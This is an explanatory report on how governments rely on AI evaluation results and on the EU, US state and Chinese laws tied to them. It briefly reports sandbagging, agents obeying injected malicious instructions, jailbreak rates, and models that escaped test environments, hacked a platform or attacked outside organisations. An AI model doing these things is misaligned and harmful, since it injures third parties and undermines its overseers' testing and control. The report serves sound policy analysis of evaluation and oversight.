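# Policymakers' reliance on AI evaluation results, and what it means for governance when those results are weak

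## What is an AI evaluation, and what does it mean to rely on one?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what its makers can stop it from doing. Companies test their own models and publish some of the results in documents called model reports or system cards. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models since November 2023, and the US Commerce Department has its own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Third-party evaluators, meaning organisations other than the developer, also test models. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Officials and legislators use the results to judge whether a new model could help someone break into a company's network or build a virus, and some laws now attach duties to those results.

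### The main kinds of evaluation

Tests differ in how closely they resemble real use and in the resources they require. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* (2025), which Wei of the think tank RAND wrote for a Washington audience, ranks them in four levels: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, long tasks with many steps, and trials that measure how much a model helps real people. Each level requires more money, time and expertise than the one before.

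A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can compare different models' scores. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, a model has to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, offer a likely reason for the tie. OpenAI had asked for a single correct answer per question, which may have been too easy to separate the two models. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required models to give every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

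In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave. CAISI's staff red-teamed agents (models that use software tools on a user's behalf) running on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek by giving them malicious instructions unrelated to the user's request. In September 2025, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that agents on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents on US frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware in a simulated environment.

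In an agent task, the model is given a goal and tools and works through the steps on its own. UK AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

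Safeguard tests focus more narrowly on the protections around a model. They usually measure how hard testers must work to find a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the newer one's.

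Human uplift studies measure how much AI helps people do a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus leading AI models. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), against five of 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the 95% interval is compatible both with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of the rate without it and with AI more than doubling it. Participants with AI did get further through the intermediate steps. The team had picked the models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, but those scores did not translate into a clear advantage in the laboratory.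 The models date from mid-2025 and are well behind those of late 2026.

### What a result is about

An evaluation result can be about a model's capabilities, its tendencies or its safeguards, and an official who confuses these can draw the wrong conclusion from a sound test.

A model's capability is what it can do when testers work to bring it out, a process called elicitation. Its propensity, or tendency, is what it does when nobody pushes it. UK AISI's work on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test, illustrates the difference. Models could sandbag when testers told them to, but AISI had found no case of a model doing so of its own accord. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes new tests for four tendencies, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on subjects outside one's competence. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences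 in these tendencies led to predictable differences in performance.

Safeguards also vary separately from capability. Using data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a standard capability benchmark and its resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A low score on a set of dangerous questions can therefore mean either that the model does not know the answers or that it knows them and refuses. If it refuses, anyone who finds a jailbreak can still get at the knowledge. Hong and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. Their trial measured the models' ability, which is not quite the same as what a member of the public could have got from the commercial product.

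CAISI's DeepSeek release covers capability, tendencies and safeguards. On capability, the best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. On tendencies, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did. On safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summarized the findings as "American AI dominates".

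### From the test to the briefing

Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in April 2026. British records of the result are unusually detailed, and they show which details were lost by the time it reached ministers and regulators.

UK AISI's testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off a security alert. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is also a small sample, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

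The institute's report included nearly all of this. The testers published the count, the token budget and the missing defences, and they mentioned a second simulation that the model failed to finish. They wrote that they "cannot say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended systems. They gave no confidence interval for the three-in-ten result. Developers often leave out more when they report results. Reed and colleagues checked the chemical and biological benchmarks in three model reports from spring 2025 and found no example questions, no full account of elicitation, and no statement of what evidence would overturn the developer's conclusions. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Incomplete reporting also occurs outside frontier AI. *Applications of Risk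 Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) covers studies of hiring software, where 21 of 28 reported results were single figures with no measure of variability.

In a letter to business leaders on 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister reported that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). They left out the ten attempts, the absence of defenders and the open question about well-defended systems. They added that, by the institute's assessment, frontier capabilities were doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months previously. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explained the basis for such figures. The institute's February estimate of 4.7 months was the doubling time for the length of narrow hacking tasks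 that models could complete with 80% reliability on a capped token budget. "Capabilities" in the letter therefore meant task length in one test suite, and only six tasks in that suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since beaten the trend, so the ministers' figure of 4 months may have been fair, but the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

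Six days after the ministers' letter, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited the same evaluation as evidence that Mythos was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. The ministers' letter had used the word "substantially", so an executive who received both would have had to guess which was right or read the evaluation. In the UK government's later *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister said that Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) "in testing". He did not say who ran the tests or under what conditions, and UK AISI's published evaluation contains no such count.

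Similar things happened to other results. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, turned a comparison of two systems on biological misuse into "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, though it kept the warning that every system remained vulnerable. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) supported a US senator's case with a footnote to the news release on DeepSeek, not to the evaluation behind it.

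Some of this loss is a normal part of briefing. Wei thinks a policymaker may have about a minute for a one-page summary, and that a score means little to such a reader unless it is linked to a concrete risk. In the Mythos case, the missing caveats probably did little damage. The ministers asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level and put basic protections in place, which is good advice whether the model succeeds in one of ten attempts or in six, as a newer version did. The missing interval would have mattered a great deal if a ban or a licence had depended on the number.

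### Four degrees of reliance

Reliance here means the use of an evaluation result in a policy decision. Scholars of policy have long sorted the ways in which officials use research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives a much-cited typology by the sociologist Carol Weiss, with instrumental use (officials apply a finding directly to a problem), conceptual use (it changes how they think) and tactical use (it serves as a move in an argument). For AI tests the instrumental kind needs splitting, because a score can either open a process or close it. That makes four degrees:

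- *The result informs.* Officials weigh it with other things and nothing follows automatically, as when Kendall and Jarvis drew on UK AISI's findings to urge companies to improve their cyber security.
- *The result triggers a procedure.* A score sets off a further step, such as a review or a duty to add protections, while the fate of the model stays open; *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) offers the hypothetical case of a rule that makes developers adopt cybersecurity mitigations if their agents score highly on a benchmark called CyBench.
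- *The result settles the decision by a threshold.* A Chinese national standard, in force since November 2025 and available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), requires that at least 90% of sampled output from a generative AI service be free of 31 listed risks.
- *The result is cited afterwards for a decision made on other grounds.* Lutnick presented the DeepSeek tests as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", after the administration's AI Action Plan had already ordered CAISI to look for security flaws and malign influence in foreign systems.

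The last example is arguable. The order of events is consistent with reliance, but proving it would take evidence of what officials would have done without the tests, and that rarely becomes public. The threshold example is also open to question, because CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, thinks it unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter parts are.

The degree of reliance on a result can also change as the result moves between offices. Asked in Parliament about requiring independent safety assessments, Britain's AI minister answered that UK AISI's role was to build evidence "to inform government decision making" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A week earlier, Ofcom had cited that evidence when it told operators of essential services to assess the risks from frontier models and act on them, in line with their existing security duties, so for those operators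 the result had come close to triggering a procedure.

### The claim of November 2024

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund, Smith and Soder, 2024), by researchers at RAND and the European think tank Interface, claimed that evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI) played an "increasingly central role" in institutional decisions and policy, but that no standards existed to promote their quality or legitimacy. It called for the EU to set up a standing taskforce to write such standards.

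The paper cited several signs that evaluations had a growing role in AI governance. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had built their safety frameworks on evaluations. At Anthropic, a model's test performance determines its safety level, which sets the protections the company must apply. In spring 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set risk thresholds and assess whether their models had crossed them. The UK and US governments had founded institutes with testing as a core task. The EU's AI Act required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. According to the paper, a result could "plausibly" lead the EU's AI Office to demand information or mitigations, take a model off the market or, in extreme cases, impose a fine.

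All of these are promises, mandates or powers. The paper contains no case of an official making a decision because of a test result, and the AI Office had not yet finalized its evaluation procedures. On the scale above, the evidence showed governments and companies preparing to let results trigger procedures and settle decisions, but it did not show governments doing so.

The other half of the claim, that standards were missing, had firmer support. The authors cited research in which rewording a benchmark's questions substantially changed the results, and they noted that there was no protocol for elicitation. They also pointed out that when Meta tested whether Llama 3 complied with harmful requests, it did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply. They named four requirements for a good evaluation, but warned that standards could themselves create a "false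 sense of security".

The quality of a result is how well it supports the conclusion someone draws from it, which depends on whether the test measured the right thing, how precisely it did so, and whether another tester would get the same answer. Its legitimacy is whether the people affected by a decision based on it have good reason to accept who did the testing, the rules they followed, and how they are held accountable. *From regional climate models to usable information* makes a similar distinction in climate research between credibility, meaning technical adequacy, and legitimacy, meaning fair production that considers different stakeholders' interests, and treats both as necessary before information can guide a decision. Even if CAISI's tests of DeepSeek were technically faultless, the company would still have grounds to object to a tester whose instructions class Chinese models as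 "adversary" systems.

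## Which laws make duties or decisions depend on evaluation results?

Laws in the European Union, China and several US states now attach legal consequences to tests of AI models. China's rules set a pass mark. In the EU and the US states, developers write their own thresholds and run their own tests, and the law binds them to what they wrote. The amount of outside checking varies.

### The European Union: from a developer's test to a fine

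Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must run and document adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers.

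El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that the Act says little beyond that phrase about what an evaluation should contain. Developers therefore have to define it themselves while specialists still disagree about methods. The Act's use of "standardised" was also optimistic, because Paskov and colleagues had found no agreed standards.

The duty has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. Developers notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when a model reaches the systemic-risk category and when a serious incident occurs. Those that have signed the EU's voluntary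 code also send the office the reports the code requires, and the others explain how they intend to comply without signing.

Four later articles determine what the AI Office and the Commission can do next. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the Commission ask for the documentation the developer had to draw up, including its test records, and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must give a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request.

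Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself if the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model.

The procedural rules adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, let the Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging. This protects later tests, since a developer that recorded the test questions could train its next model on them.

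The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure the Commission may then request, and by its wording only one depends on an evaluation. The Commission may ask for risk mitigation where its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It may ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model wherever that is "necessary and appropriate", with no mention of an evaluation. It may also ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and legal representation. That clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the testing duty.

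If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before it has opened formal proceedings.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules, including by refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond.

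Developers can be fined for breaking the rules, but a worrying evaluation score is not in itself a breach. For example, a developer breaks no rule if it properly measures its model's ability to break into networks, finds that the model is very good at it, reports this and holds the model back. However, a developer that tests carelessly infringes Article 55 even if its model is harmless. In principle, the quality of a test is therefore a legal question in the EU, and the AI Office needs some idea of what a good test looks like.

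### What the Code of Practice demands of a test

That idea comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Companies sign the Code voluntarily. CSET describes signatories as gaining a "presumption of conformity" with the EU AI Act, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

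Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. Their tests must be at least state of the art, cover a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities where relevant, and include open-ended probing for unexpected behaviour. An appendix requires internal validity (the result is true of the test setting), external validity (it holds outside that setting) and reproducibility. Paskov and colleagues had asked for these three qualities and a fourth, portability (different organisations can run the same test), which the appendix leaves out.

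The rules on elicitation are more concrete. If the danger is criminal misuse, the company's testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the criminals could. They must also test it with the tools it will have in real use and guard against sandbagging. Testers need the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to spot refusals and software bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. It also requires companies to test their safeguards under attack, more thoroughly the more the release decision depends on them.

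For each risk, the company then compares the results with tiers it has defined itself, based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The company adds a safety margin for errors, such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. The Code contains no tiers of its own, so two companies with identical test results could reach different decisions and both comply.

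The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. The Code closes the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in published model reports. A report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, a description of how testers elicited the model's abilities, and the foreseeable conditions under which the safety argument would fail. The AI Office can ask for more samples. These rules improve what the regulator sees, but a report to the AI Office does not by itself help outside researchers.

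Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A company that searches early and finds nobody qualified may proceed without them, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty. A company may also skip external testing for a risk if it can show that its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. For this, the company must foresee no new risk scenario, know of no change in the model that would materially raise the risk, and find that the model scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or immaterial differences.

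The exemption saves effort on minor updates, but it also lets the result of a quick benchmark determine whether a stricter test takes place. If the benchmark misses a new ability, the external evaluators who might have caught it never see the model. The reference model may itself have had little testing, because the Code lets companies use a model released before the Code was published if they have enough insight into it and no reason to think it unsafe.

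### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office used its new powers to request information within a month of getting them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) was already reporting on them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

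Most of the requests had little to do with testing. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data received questions about transparency and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the companies had replied and that the AI Office was still analysing their answers in early November.

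The office was also preparing to run its own tests. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and Mätzler also lists a new tool for whistleblowers. The Commission was building secure environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing a report by the German news site Heise.

Accidents during testing have since taken up much of the Commission's attention. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during testing. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had gone online during tests and attacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, and how the companies had changed their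 risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but conceded that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these accidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act extends to models that escape a test environment, and the Act contains exemptions for research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act might not cover an accident during the test of an unreleased model, even though it requires developers to test.

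According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026, or in January if the decision slipped. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission had therefore used its Article 91 power to request information, but there was no public sign of an evaluation under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93. News of accidents, rather than test scores, had prompted its toughest questions.

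Campaigners want the Commission to go further. In a November open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked for the full sequence of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. The Commission's work on its own test environments suggests that it sees the same weakness. Until those environments are running, the AI Office mostly has to judge developers' tests from their documentation.

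### The American states: the developer's own framework as law

US federal law does not require developers to test their frontier models, and binding duties come from the states. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord in September that promises audits and outside evaluation, and that the president called this approach "self-policing".

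California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the protections it applies in response, and its use of outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models in use inside the company, normally every three months.

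The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a false statement about following the framework.

SB 53 makes a developer's own testing commitments legally binding. A company that promises to test whether its model helps people make biological weapons breaks the law if it skips the test, but a company that promises only a short multiple-choice quiz complies by running it, however little the quiz reveals. The law sets no minimum standard for tests comparable to the Code's rules on elicitation. It also gives cautious companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since each precise commitment is one more they could breach.

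There is a reasonable case for laws that don't prescribe particular tests. El Filali and Bedar found that several regulatory systems avoid doing so, and they attribute this to evaluation being so technical and fast-changing that prescribed tests would soon be out of date. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies' frameworks and notice when a company weakens its own, because SB 53 requires a published justification for any material change. The EU Code and SB 53 are similar enough that one document can draw on both, and METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, has written an example framework that does so and put it in the public domain for developers to copy.

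New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes duties close to California's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as New York's law and, from 2028, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in any state. How much the audits add will depend on what auditors examine. An auditor who only confirms that a company followed its framework would also approve the multiple-choice quiz, while one who checks whether the company's tests support its conclusions would be doing something that the California and New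 York laws leave to the developer.

In October 2026, California created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. SB 53, however, does not require an audit.

### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would bring much of this into federal law. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation. It was still pending when they wrote in late October.

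The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they took part. It has not become law, and it will lapse if this Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

### China: a pass mark

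Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have required a security assessment for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Providers of these services must also register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They can do the assessment themselves or hire someone else, and they submit the results when they apply to register.

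A national standards committee published criteria in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and invasion of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two further sets of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of ordinary ones. Without the limit on unnecessary refusals, a model could easily pass by refusing everything sensitive.

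The national standard now in force was developed from this document and keeps its list of risks and pass rate. No other law or standard discussed here has as clear a numeric threshold.

A 90% score on a sample of 1,000 answers has a margin of error of about two percentage points, which makes it far more precise than UK AISI's three-in-ten result for Claude Mythos Preview. Its weak point is validity, because the provider writes the question bank and easy questions raise the score. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also putting large batches of their own questions to companies' models, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping.

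The threshold's legal force is less clear than its numerical value. The standard is formally recommended, and it matters mainly because the regulator can use it when deciding on registration.

China's evaluation requirement had been in force for more than a year when, in November 2024, Paskov and colleagues called the EU the "first and only jurisdiction" to mandate evaluations of general-purpose AI. Taken literally, their statement was too strong. China's regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, while the EU's duty did not apply to anyone until August 2025.

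More narrowly, the EU does appear to have been the first to require tests for systemic risks, which the Code specifies as including help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Article 55 applies to the models themselves. China's test applies to public services and mainly measures whether their answers contain forbidden or harmful content, so a chatbot could pass it with 99% and still be very good at hacking.

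### The laws side by side

| Law | Who must test | What goes to whom | What a result can trigger | Who checks the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk; under the Code, external evaluators too, with exceptions | Model Report and serious incidents to the AI Office | Under the Code, the developer must hold the model back; the Commission can ask for information, mitigation or withdrawal, and can fine breaches | The AI Office, which can run its own tests |
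| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers, under their own frameworks | Summaries of results to the public; internal-use assessments and incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Whatever the developer's framework prescribes; penalties for not following it | No required audit; the attorney general enforces |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, under their own frameworks | Framework to the public; incidents to the state | Whatever the framework prescribes; fines for violations | No required audit |
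| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Similar to California and New York | Similar to California and New York | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| California auditor laws (signed October 2026) | No testing duty | Not applicable | Not applicable | A state process validates auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Developers, with independent third-party evaluation | Not settled | Not settled | Third-party evaluators |
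| China's generative AI measures and national standard | Providers of public services, or assessors they hire | Assessment results to the CAC | Registration or refusal, with a 90% pass rate as the benchmark | The CAC, which also questions models itself |

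## How do governments use test results that no law requires?

No British or US federal law requires developers to submit frontier models for government testing. Both governments test such models anyway, because developers have agreed to it. In 2026, officials in Washington also began to use that access to influence when a new model reached the public.

### What the two institutes test, and who hears about it

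UK AISI measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks, biological research and software development, and it tests their safeguards by attacking them. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reports that the institute has tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards or get them to do something illicit. Testers found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly one for every 30 attempts, and every model was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Safeguards that fail this often give poor protection against someone who can try thousands of times.

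The institute's findings don't bind anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models for testing, but according to Raconteur they have repeatedly objected that the British and American institutes use different methods.

CAISI evaluates AI models under written agreements with their developers. The first two, announced in August 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

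Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. CAISI does not explain why, but presumably some of the most informative questions about weapons are secret.

CAISI shares its findings with the developers, who can use them to improve their products but don't have to. Staff from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes. The public learns much less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

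Ofcom's letter to operators of essential services is the best-documented case of another British public body acting on a UK AISI result. AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview gave Ofcom a specific reason to write that month, though it might have written anyway because ministers had just sent their own letter.

Raconteur also reported that the Financial Conduct Authority and the NHS would soon update their guidance on AI in light of the institute's findings. It cited no announcement from either body, so this is weak evidence.

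### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for testing models before release. The process covers only cyber capabilities, although both institutes also test models' knowledge of biology.

The first step is a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), were to develop it. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The order does not mention CAISI.

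The second step is a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number for the threshold and does not define the term further. It leaves the determination to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides on each model, or does both.

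The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as a gatekeeper. It says that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, although it usually can when federal agencies set standards. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold is also classified, and the government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

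Everything after that is optional for the developer. The developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" who get the model early so that they can use it to secure critical infrastructure.

News reports, such as Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) for the German broadcaster DW, have often described this as 30 days before public release. In the order, however, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners. The government would see the model first, then the partners, then the public, with no limit on how long the partners' stage could last.

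The order's last safeguard for developers is that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. But officials keep whatever powers other laws give them, as a later section of the order explicitly states. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department had used one of those powers, export control, to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision on its model could not sue under the order.

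The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies that attended a White House meeting in early August agreed to it, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. Both accounts may be right, because the administration kept the framework private. The administration had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

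### The first model: GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month when its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. A source told the news site Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

The next day, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

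The source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, which compares it with another company's model rather than with a set threshold. The classified benchmark that was supposed to supply a threshold was not due until August.

OpenAI did have its own threshold, the "critical" level in its safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of the model, found the beginnings of an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) but did not complete one. OpenAI therefore judged that it fell below the critical level. The government's view and OpenAI's are compatible, since a model can be about as good at hacking as Mythos and still fall short of OpenAI's top level. But the two views led to different conclusions about whether the model was ready for general release.

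The government had also been less concerned about a similar model a few days earlier. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model that scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test and rivalled Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) found little political pushback and asked what had really triggered the administration's concerns about Anthropic's models. One possible reason is that OpenAI presented the update as part of its work with cybersecurity companies and researchers, while it planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone. If so, officials were reacting to who would get the capability as much as to the test result.

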